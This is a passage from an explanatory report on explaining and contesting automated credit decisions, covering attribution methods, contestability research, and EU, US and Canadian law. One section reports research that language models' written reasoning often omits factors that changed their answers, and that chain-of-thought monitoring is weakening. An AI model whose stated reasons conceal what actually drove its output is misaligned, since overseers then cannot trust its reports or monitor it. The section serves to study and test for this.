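| Shapley values | How far did each input move this score from the reference? | Many runs of the model, or its internal trees; reference cases | Screen; letter, if it names the reference |
| LIME | What does the model respond to near this case? | Often thousands of runs; a chosen neighbourhood | Screen; vendor's own debugging |
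| Counterfactual | What change would have flipped the decision? | Many runs or the full model; limits on what may change | Letter |
| Anchor | Which facts settle this decision, almost whatever the rest? | Many runs; realistic made-up cases | Screen; letter, if the rule is short |
| Similar cases | Which past cases resemble this one? | Stored cases; a measure of similarity | Screen |
| Permutation importance | Which inputs does accuracy depend on? | One run through the data per shuffle; known outcomes | Document |
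| Partial dependence and ICE | How does the output change with one input? | Many runs; representative data | Document; one person's curve on a screen |
| Averaged Shapley values | Which inputs move scores most overall? | Shapley values for many cases | Document |
| Surrogate | What simple rule roughly matches the model? | Model outputs for many cases; a measure of agreement | Document |
| Readable model | How does the model decide, in general and here? | The model itself | All three, in suitable wording |

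Access to the model and data often limits the choice of explanation method before suitability is considered. A bank that rents a scoring service can usually run the model but not look inside it, so only the vendor can use the fast tree calculation or find the provably smallest counterfactual. But the bank holds its own customers' records, which are needed for a sensible reference group. If the contract doesn't cover explanations, neither the bank nor the vendor may be able to produce a good one.

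Most of these outputs need rewriting before an applicant sees them. *Transparency and Accountability* reports that studies have repeatedly found that end users don't want technical details and wouldn't expect to understand them. Supervisors may want more than any of the methods can supply. The chapter describes radiologists who were asked what they would need to know before trusting an AI system for cancer prognosis. They wanted to know how it compared with human experts, what data its developers had trained it on, which cases were difficult for it, and whether it had information they lacked.

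## What mathematical analysis shows an explanation can prove

Suppose the bank has explained its decision correctly, so the woman it refused knows how her three figures led to a score of 24 when she needed 40. She still thinks the bank is wrong about her. Whether the explanation can help her prove it depends on what "wrong" means.

### Four levels of contestability

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) starts from the decision maker's aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Its decision is *normatively correct* if it matches whether the applicant would repay, so refusing the woman is normatively correct only if she would have defaulted. Nobody can know this when she applies, so the bank works with probabilities and sets a threshold, say an 80% chance of repayment. Its decision is *epistemically correct* if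 it applies that threshold to the true probability for people with her figures. If 70% of them repay, refusing her is epistemically correct, even though she would probably have repaid.

The bank doesn't know the true probability either. It has a model's estimate, based on records that may contain errors. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest ground for reversing a decision to the weakest:

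- *Normative contestability*: the decision gets the fact wrong, because she would have repaid.
- *Epistemic contestability*: the decision doesn't fit the true probability for someone with her true figures.
- *Somewhere contestability*: the model makes an epistemically incorrect decision about some possible applicant with similar figures.
- *Somewhere inaccuracy*: the model's estimate is off for some similar applicant, though all the decisions nearby may be right.

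The last two levels give the bank little reason to change its mind, since most models make errors somewhere near any given case.

### Why an error nearby doesn't overturn a decision

People usually find fault with a model by comparing an explanation with a rule of thumb, such as "similar applicants should get the same decision" or "a higher income shouldn't hurt". Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the rule is true, which is the best case for the applicant, and prove what follows when an explanation conflicts with it. A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with the rule establishes somewhere contestability, while a conflicting LIME explanation establishes only somewhere inaccuracy, and only if LIME's linear approximation fits the model closely enough.

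Their counterexample shows why. It describes each applicant by a single number x between 0 and 1, which is also the applicant's true probability of repaying, and the bank lends when it estimates that probability to be above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for applicants below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 is refused and told that 0.26 would have been enough. Two people so alike should get the same decision, so the model must be wrong about one of them. Its mistake is approving the applicant at 0.26, who has only a 26% chance of repaying, and the refusal at 0.2 is correct.

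LIME does no better at 0.6. Its line slopes downwards there, which implies that better applicants are worse risks. This describes the model correctly but is wrong about real applicants, even though the model makes the right decision for everyone within 0.1 of this applicant.

The researchers also found a conflict in real data on 1,000 German borrowers. A decision tree refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for 38 more shouldn't turn a refusal into an approval, so at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. The tree also performed poorly overall, classifying 68% of test cases correctly when approving everyone would have achieved about 70%.

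The result for anchors is less general than it looks, because the rule of thumb in the counterexample covers only the applicant's neighbours. If a true rule covered the applicant too, such as that anyone with savings above a certain level should get the loan, refusing her would be wrong. To show this, she would have to prove the rule but wouldn't need the anchor.

### Evidence that warrants reversal

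Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify overturning a decision: equally good models that disagree, wrong input data, and relevant facts the model did not use.

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that starts the process. Suppose the bank trained 100 models in the same way, and 30 of them would approve the woman. At least 30 models must then be wrong about her, because 70 are wrong if she should be approved and 30 are wrong if she should be refused. A model picked at random therefore had at least a 30% chance of being wrong, provided that her data are accurate and the bank has no reason to prefer the model it uses. Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to receive this information. But this minimum is the smaller of the two shares, so it can't exceed 50%. It can't show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right,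 so it is a better reason to review the refusal than to reverse it automatically.

The woman has a stronger case if the input data are wrong. If she proves that the missed payment belongs to somebody else, the bank's own model would approve her, and the bank could dispute that she should be approved only by doubting the model. She needs to see the data on her file to find such an error, and she needs to run the model with the corrected figures to learn whether the error affected the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues call being able to run the model in this way *what-if access* and propose it for a limited set of inputs.

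She may also have a two-year contract that guarantees her income, which the model doesn't take into account. The refusal can then be right given her three figures alone but wrong once the contract is considered. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on the principle that people should base their beliefs on all available evidence. They offer a proof that more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, but the proof holds only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose 200 applicants look alike and 182 of them would repay. A bank that requires more than a 90% chance of repayment lends to all of them and makes 18 mistakes. A new fact then splits them into 100 people of whom 93 would repay and 100 of whom 89 would. The bank now refuses the second group and makes 96 mistakes, 7 by lending and 89 by refusing. Its losses still fall if a default costs nine times as much as turning away a good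 customer, which is what a 90% threshold implies. The principle is therefore sound for the bank, but it doesn't guarantee that fewer people are wrongly refused.

### Enough for a review

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) sets a lower standard, under which information supports contestation if it shows a possibility of error serious enough to trigger a review. By that standard, the German applicant who should have asked for 38 more has a good case. The two papers disagree mainly about how much an applicant should have to show, and less about what a counterfactual shows.

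A counterfactual is strongest when it changes only an input that the decision maker isn't allowed to use. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" proves that the output depended on race with everything else held fixed. The applicant can use it without knowing anything about true probabilities, and even if a smaller change would also have led to an interview. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside such ethical grounds, which partly explains why they are more pessimistic about counterfactuals.

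A counterfactual can reveal discrimination only if someone tests the right change. Huang and Grote note that an applicant might fail as a white person and fail as a man, but pass as a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing every combination of protected attributes, which means 7 combinations for three attributes and 1,023 for ten. Proving indirect discrimination takes more evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and was turned down for service jobs after taking personality tests. A counterfactual could show that he was denied an interview because of his test result. He would also have to show that the disorder lowered his result and was not relevant to the work.

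Counterfactuals are less useful for finding other errors. In one invented case, a model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. The man has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. A counterfactual about diet would show him the pattern the model used, but he would need medical knowledge to see why it doesn't fit him. In another invented case, a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt ratio on file. The applicant will notice the mistake only if her counterfactual happens to be about debt, whereas a copy of her record would reveal any error in it.

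Decision makers can also choose counterfactuals that give people nothing to contest. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people query the model themselves, with a case worker to help them choose their questions. They would limit the number of questions, because unlimited answers could reveal the model or other people's data. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar what-if access.

### Different methods, different answers

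Shapley values attribute more of the refused woman's lower score to her debt (−11 points) than to her missed payment (−8). Changing one figure at a time reverses the order, because she would gain 14 points with an average debt ratio and 16 with no missed payment. Both calculations are correct. They differ because Shapley values divide the extra penalty for having both problems between the two factors, and compare her with someone who has half a missed payment rather than none.

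Such conflicts are common. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. *XALIGN* (2026), a paper on comparing explanations visually, reports that practising data scientists described disagreement in interviews as a common problem that they had no streamlined way to resolve.

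*GRANITE* (2026) traces these conflicts to how methods handle interactions and inputs that depend on each other. It divides cases into regions where those effects are small. In the loan example, the penalty never applies to applicants with a debt ratio of 35 or less, so their formula is a plain sum and attribution methods agree if they use the same reference. Disagreement can therefore help the vendor find an interaction, and *XALIGN* recommends treating it as a source of insight. Disagreement is less welcome to an applicant, because the bank can pick whichever method it likes.

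The choice of reference gives the bank even more freedom. Many tools for images and neural networks compare each case with an input of all zeros. Here, that would be a loan applicant with no income, debts or missed payments, who would score 60 because they have no debts. Compared with that applicant, the woman's income of 36 thousand raises her score by 18 points, whereas compared with the average applicant it lowers her score by 2.

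Explanations can also differ between nearly identical cases. For an applicant with a missed payment, the Shapley value of the missed payment is −5 at a debt ratio of 35 and −8 at a ratio of 35.1. This change is accurate, because the score itself drops by 6 points. LIME, by contrast, can give two different explanations for the same case, because it generates its comparison cases at random. An applicant who compares her letter with a friend's can't tell whether a difference comes from the model or from randomness in the explanation method.

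### Proofs that some explanations are impossible

Retraining a model can change its explanations too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A *faithful* ranking matches the order of importance in the model, a *stable* one stays the same for every retrained version, and a *complete* one puts every pair of inputs in order.

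The proof is short. Income and the debt ratio carry some of the same information, so one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another may produce a model that relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking has to put the same one first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of the models. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a proof-checking language.

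Researchers found unstable rankings of inputs in 68% of 77 public data sets. On one set of breast cancer data, they trained 50 models on the same cases with different seeds, and 102 of the 435 pairs of inputs had an unstable order. When models differ only in their seeds, explanations of single cases are at least as unstable on average. Auditors face the same problem when they use SHAP to check whether a model relies on a proxy for race, because retraining can reverse the result. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models that make the same predictions but differ in their attributions.

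Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. That suits a vendor's document about a type of model but not a refusal letter, because at least 24 of those models never scored the applicant. In the letter, a bank could instead report correlated inputs as a group, such as "your income and debts together". *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this with a different proof, which shows that attributions to single inputs can fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that grouped attributions avoid the problem.

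*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for flexible models such as neural networks, users of certain attribution methods can't in general do better than random guessing when they infer how the output responds to a change in an input. The result covers methods, including SHAP, whose shares add up to the gap between the output and the reference, and which treat inputs separately whenever the model does.

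Two hypothetical models use only income. Both give an applicant who earns 60 thousand an attribution of +10, measured against a reference of 40 thousand. In the first model, the score rises by half a point per thousand. In the second, it rises by one point per thousand up to 55 thousand and then falls at the same rate. A small pay rise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second, but she could not tell from the +10 which model was used.

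The theorem is about the worst case. If the model is known to be a plain sum, attributions do reveal how it behaves. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard data sets. They propose defining the question and then running the model repeatedly with changed inputs, which is another argument for what-if access.

A dishonest vendor could exploit these weaknesses. Sarpong and Commey cite several studies in which researchers changed attributions almost at will with hardly any effect on the predictions. A model that relies on a forbidden input could therefore have harmless-looking explanations. Auditors need access to the model itself, because the vendor's explanations are weak evidence that it doesn't use such an input.

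### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin responds to such problems in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. An explanation that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

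Her claim that readable models are often just as accurate applies to data with meaningful columns, such as income and debts. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that uses age, sex and the number of past offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses far more information. The German credit data also support her claim, but only weakly. A decision tree limited to three levels of questions classified 73% of cases correctly, against 68% for a tree with no limit. But unlimited trees are known to fit chance patterns in their training data, and 73% is barely better than approving everyone.

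Critics reply that images and free text have no meaningful columns, so nobody can write a short list of rules for reading a scan. Rudin points to neural networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, but these networks are harder to read than a points system. Critics also argue that reliability comes from testing. Huang and Grote cite the view that a model with a good record on suitable test data can be trusted whether or not anyone can read it. Equally, being able to read a model does not show that it is reliable. The loan formula is readable, but nobody has tested it on self-employed people.

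A readable model can be arbitrary too. Caraker and colleagues show that the problem is most extreme for the *lasso*, a popular way of building short linear models. When several inputs are correlated, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and which one it keeps can be an accident. The applicant would learn exactly what the model used, but an equally good model might have used different inputs.

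Despite these replies, much of Rudin's argument still holds for decisions based on tabular data, such as lending. For such decisions, a readable model removes any doubt about whether the explanation matches what the model does, often with little loss of accuracy. It seems reasonable to expect vendors of opaque lending models to show that they tried a readable one and that it did worse.

### Ten methods rated against the AI Act

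A vendor who uses an opaque model must choose a method to explain it. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. The table gives four of the properties. The first two measure aspects of faithfulness, stability is whether similar cases get similar explanations, and brevity is one aspect of complexity.

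| Method | Names only inputs that matter | Misses none that matter | Stability | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| RuleSHAP (rules guided by SHAP) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| RuleFit (rules plus a linear model) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Surrogate decision tree | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Partial dependence | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| ICE curves | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
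| CEM (smallest decisive set of inputs) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| DiCE (several varied counterfactuals) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

These scores are expert judgments. The researchers had ChatGPT 4o draft them, then reviewed the literature and changed every one. They also judged which properties each part of the AI Act requires, and combined these judgments with the first scores into an overall score between 0 and 1. SHAP scored highest throughout, with 0.80 for explanations to affected people (Article 86), 0.84 for information and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) and 0.76 for technical documentation (Article 11).

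The rankings depend on how the formula combines the ratings. Anchors came second for Article 86 with 0.68, despite the lowest possible rating for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues consider mandatory under that article. The formula averages faithfulness, robustness and complexity, so Anchors' brevity offset its low stability rating. SHAP's rating of 5 for missing nothing is also hard to reconcile with the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that an input can have an attribution of zero and still affect the output. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance. The table is most useful as a list of weaknesses to check before choosing a method.

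### What a supervisor can gain

Faithfulness and stability don't show whether an explanation will improve anyone's decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure that potential with decision theory. They imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how every piece of information relates to the outcome and always takes the best action:

value of information = best expected result with it − best expected result without it

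Suppose that 70 of every 100 loan applicants would repay, and that the bank measures performance by the number of correct decisions. Without the applicants' files, the ideal reasoner would approve everyone and get 70 right. Suppose it would get 82 right with the files, so the files add 12 correct decisions per 100. Suppose also that it would get 78 right if it saw only the loan officer's own decisions, made without explanations. Information that the officer isn't already using could then add only 4 more correct decisions per 100.

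An explanation can't give an ideal reasoner any information about the outcome that isn't already in the files, because the computer produces the explanation from the inputs and the output. It can help a human officer only by supplying information she doesn't have or by drawing her attention to something in the file that she missed. If her decisions already reflect everything useful in the file, even a perfectly faithful explanation can't improve them.

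Guo and colleagues applied the test to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and did poorly on their own, so they had plenty of room to improve. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the gain probably didn't come from the content of the explanation. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that people's own judgments didn't already reflect, and accuracy changed by −2 to +1 percentage points.

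A bank could run this test before paying for an explanation tool, using past files and a sample of its officers' decisions. The test would cover only applicants whom the bank had accepted, and it would measure only the quality of decisions, although an explanation that doesn't help the officer may still show the applicant that her record is wrong.

### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write out reasons for their own decisions, and many now produce a chain of reasoning before they answer. These texts are not guaranteed to describe what caused the output, even though they read like local explanations. Researchers at Anthropic traced how a model added 36 and 59, and found one internal path that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the addition, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one (Lindsey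 and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, which showed that the hint had influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

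Written reasoning is still useful evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that monitors who could read a model's reasoning caught far more misbehaviour than those who saw only its actions and answers. But models may come to depend on written reasoning less. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

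If a bank used a language model to assess loan files, it could adapt the hint test. It would change one detail in a file, such as the applicant's surname, and run the changed file several times, since a language model's answers can vary by chance. If the decision consistently changed and the written reasons never mentioned the name, the bank would know the reasons were incomplete. If nothing changed, it would know only that this change of surname did not affect the result for that file.

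## What the law says affected people must be told

Several laws entitle the refused loan applicant to some kind of explanation. They differ on when the right applies and whether the explanation has to cover the decision about her, the system in general, or both. The most detailed case law is European and concerns the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

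### When the GDPR applies

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

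Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR all require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Under Articles 13 and 14, an organisation must provide it around the time it obtains someone's data, before it has decided anything, so it can only explain the system in general. Under Article 15, a person can ask for the same information later, including after a refusal, when a local explanation is also possible, but the article doesn't mention one. The word "explanation" occurs only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. In 2017 the scholars Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR gave people no right to have individual decisions explained.

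Some national courts also accepted global information as sufficient. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that the Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the aggregate weights that apply to all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. For the loan, income would have the largest weight, although it mattered least in the woman's own case.

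In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision and that the agency had only supplied a number. If so, the bank would have had to explain a score without knowing how it was calculated, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have had no duty to explain it. The court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, but gave no figure for "strongly". The rule clearly applies if loan officers overturn one score in a thousand, but a bank whose officers overturn one in three could argue that people make its decisions.

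### The 10-euro phone contract

The leading case on the content of an explanation is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the EU. A customer, identified in the court papers as CK, could not get a mobile phone contract in Austria that would have cost 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough.

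CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already told her. It had sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

That statement explains very little. If a score depended equally on age, address and sex, CK would still not know which of them counted against her, or whether a different address would have changed the result. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the law, because its information did not allow CK to understand how it had arrived at her score.

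The judgment was final, but CK still got nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already done enough. She challenged that decision, and the Vienna court that heard her case appointed an expert to work out what exactly Dun & Bradstreet owed her. The expert listed four items as the minimum:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
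- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company assigned to her on each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

To let CK check these answers, the expert added a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She had good reason to check, because the score the company had sent her showed very good credit standing, yet the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay 10 euros a month. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required, and whether CK was entitled to enough information to verify what the company told her.

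### The ruling of February 2025

The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful". The Dutch version of the GDPR uses a word for useful, the Romanian version uses a word for relevant, and the English and German words can refer to either intelligibility or value. The judges decided that these meanings complement each other, so the information has to be useful and relevant as well as easy to understand. They then reasoned that the right exists mainly so that people can give their point of view and contest the decision, and that people can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

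Paragraph 57 therefore recognises "a genuine right to an explanation". The right covers both how the decision-making mechanism works and the result it produced for the person affected, so it is a right to both global and local information. Aggregate weights alone, which satisfied the Amsterdam court, no longer seem to be enough. Under paragraph 58, the company must also explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.

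The judges also held that a company can't satisfy the right by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. It must explain things simply enough for the person to understand which of her data it used, however complex the system is. In paragraph 62, they suggest that a national court could, for example, accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation.

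For the loan, the bank could tell the woman that it used her income, debt ratio and missed payments, and that a debt ratio of 28 instead of 38 would have brought her to the pass mark. It could add that a higher income raises anyone's score, that debts and missed payments lower it, and that having both high debts and a missed payment takes off extra points. Telling her only about the debt ratio would probably not be enough, because she wouldn't learn that the bank also used her income.

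The ruling is less clear about whether a person must be able to check the explanation she receives. The Court of Justice did not go through the expert's list item by item. It said that a person can use the ordinary right to a copy of her data to find errors in them, and that CK could use it to get the profile behind the refusal if she had never received it. It also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why that profile differed from the score it had sent her. But it did not say that CK must receive enough information to test the explanation herself. A company must tell the truth about what it "actually applied", but the person will usually have to trust the company's account or go to an authority that can check it.

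### Who decides what is a trade secret

Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and can order full or partial disclosure. The expert's list of other customers' scores would go through this procedure.

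The company can therefore no longer decide for itself what to withhold. The law in the United States can be very different. Górski cites the Loomis case, in which Wisconsin's courts accepted the secrecy of the COMPAS reoffending score because there were separate reasons for the decision.

The European procedure is slow, however. More than five years passed between the final Austrian judgment and the ruling from Luxembourg. Even then, the national court still had to decide the case itself, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Few people would pursue a case for that long over 10 euros a month. The ruling is more useful to later applicants, who can quote it in a letter.

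### The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, can cover decisions in which a person plays a real part, which the GDPR's rule does not. It applies when a deployer makes a decision *on the basis of* a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* from agentliability-eu.pages.dev notes that this includes decisions with a human in the loop. High-risk uses include hiring, education and, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, credit scoring.

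The person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The second explanation is local, but it concerns the decision and not the score. If a loan officer refused the woman because of her score of 24 and because her employer had just closed, the closure would be a main element even though it was not an input to the model. A deployer could also plausibly name the score as a main element without explaining how the model produced it. The GDPR ruling would not allow that for a fully automated refusal.

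Article 86 also applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right elsewhere (Article 86(3)). Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) already provides that right. Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so a bank can't avoid it by having an officer sign off on the decision. Consumers can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

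"Logic" mainly calls for a global explanation and "effects on the decision" for a local one, so the directive appears to require both. Górski still finds its content vague. A lender could read "logic" as anything from the fact that it used an AI system to a full set of formulas. But the wording is close enough to the GDPR's that courts could borrow from the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, so it now gives the woman her most useful right in the EU for an ordinary consumer loan. The directive doesn't cover loans secured on a home. If a bank officer refused her a mortgage partly because of a score, neither the directive nor the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions would help her much, but Article 86 could.

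### Whether the 2026 amendment postponed Article 86

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Companies could not easily prepare for the high-risk rules because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. These are the main dates that now matter for explanations:

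| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | All provisions without a date of their own, including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems already in use that are meant for public authorities |

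The amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, so it did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that obligations the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates. The artificialintelligenceact.eu page on Article 86 gives that date as 2 August 2026.

Even so, hardly anyone may be able to use the right yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, until December 2027 for credit scoring and hiring. One reading is that no system is legally high-risk before then. Another is that some systems already are, because Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list already exists. But under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market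 before the high-risk rules start only if the design changes significantly after that date. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that "operator" includes the deployer. On both readings, a rejected job applicant can't yet rely on Article 86.

The exemption could also last well beyond 2027. Under a literal reading of Article 111(2), a bank never owes anyone an explanation under Article 86 if its scoring system was on the market before the deadline and the design stays the same. A recital of the amending regulation extends the exemption to later copies of the same model. A court might reject the literal reading, since the recital is about sparing companies new requirements and certification, not about taking rights away from the people they assess. Until a court decides, deployers have an incentive to keep old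 systems.

The penalty for breaching Article 86 is uncertain too. In most cases it will depend on what each member state sets, because the Act's fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover apply to a list of articles that doesn't include Article 86. The agentliability-eu.pages.dev guide nevertheless puts breaches of Article 86 in that band.

### Specific reasons in the United States

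US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit for about half a century, since long before modern machine learning was used in lending. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just write that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. The applicant has a right only to a local explanation, so the lender need not describe its model in general.

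The regulation's official commentary gives more detail on method than any of the European texts. A lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons based on factors the system actually scored, and may not leave out any principal reason. The lender can identify the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

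If the bank compares the refused woman with the average applicant, a notice with two reasons would name her debts and the missed payment. If it compares her with the applicant who only just passed despite a missed payment, the notice would name her debts and income. The commentary's methods also assume that each factor has its own points, and they don't show how to divide a penalty for a combination of two factors.

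A US notice can be very short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender could write "debt ratio" without adding that a ratio of 28 would have been enough. The European ruling requires a fuller explanation.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, applied the rule to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders may not tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if it doesn't reflect the real one. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not change the rule, which has no exception for models that are hard to explain.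 The changes to Regulation B that the bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned other matters, chiefly practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group.

### Colorado, California and Canada

Regulation B covers only credit. In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law, SB 24-205, for decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other important services. It would have required deployers to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how and how much the AI system contributed, and the types and sources of the data it processed. The legislature postponed that law before it took effect. Colorado's newer law, SB 26-189, takes effect in January 2027.

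California's privacy agency has adopted rules for automated systems that replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions. Businesses using them must comply from January 2027. They must give consumers a global explanation in advance, in a notice on how the system processes personal data to reach its output. If a consumer asks afterwards, they must also explain the logic as it applied to her and how they used the output in her case. These requirements resemble the GDPR's, but they often won't help loan applicants, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data covered by federal financial privacy law.

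Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, so it covers decisions on matters such as benefits and permits, but not decisions by banks. How much a department must explain depends on the system's impact level, which runs from I to IV and reflects how serious and how reversible the system's effects are. The department determines the level by filling in a questionnaire before using the system. Under the original 2019 directive, a level I system needed only a general explanation of common results, for example on an FAQ page. At level II, people could ask for an explanation of a refusal. At levels III and IV, the department had to send one with every refusal.

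This takes less work than explaining everything to everyone, and a person who has lost something important gets an explanation without having to know that she can ask for one. The weak point is the questionnaire, because the department that wants to use the system fills it in.

| Law | Decisions it covers | Explanation of the individual decision | Explanation of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Fully automated ones, including scores on which others draw strongly | How the person's data led to the result | Procedure and principles, in plain words |
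| AI Act, Article 86 | Those based on a high-risk system's output, if no other EU law gives the right | Main elements of the decision | The system's role in the procedure |
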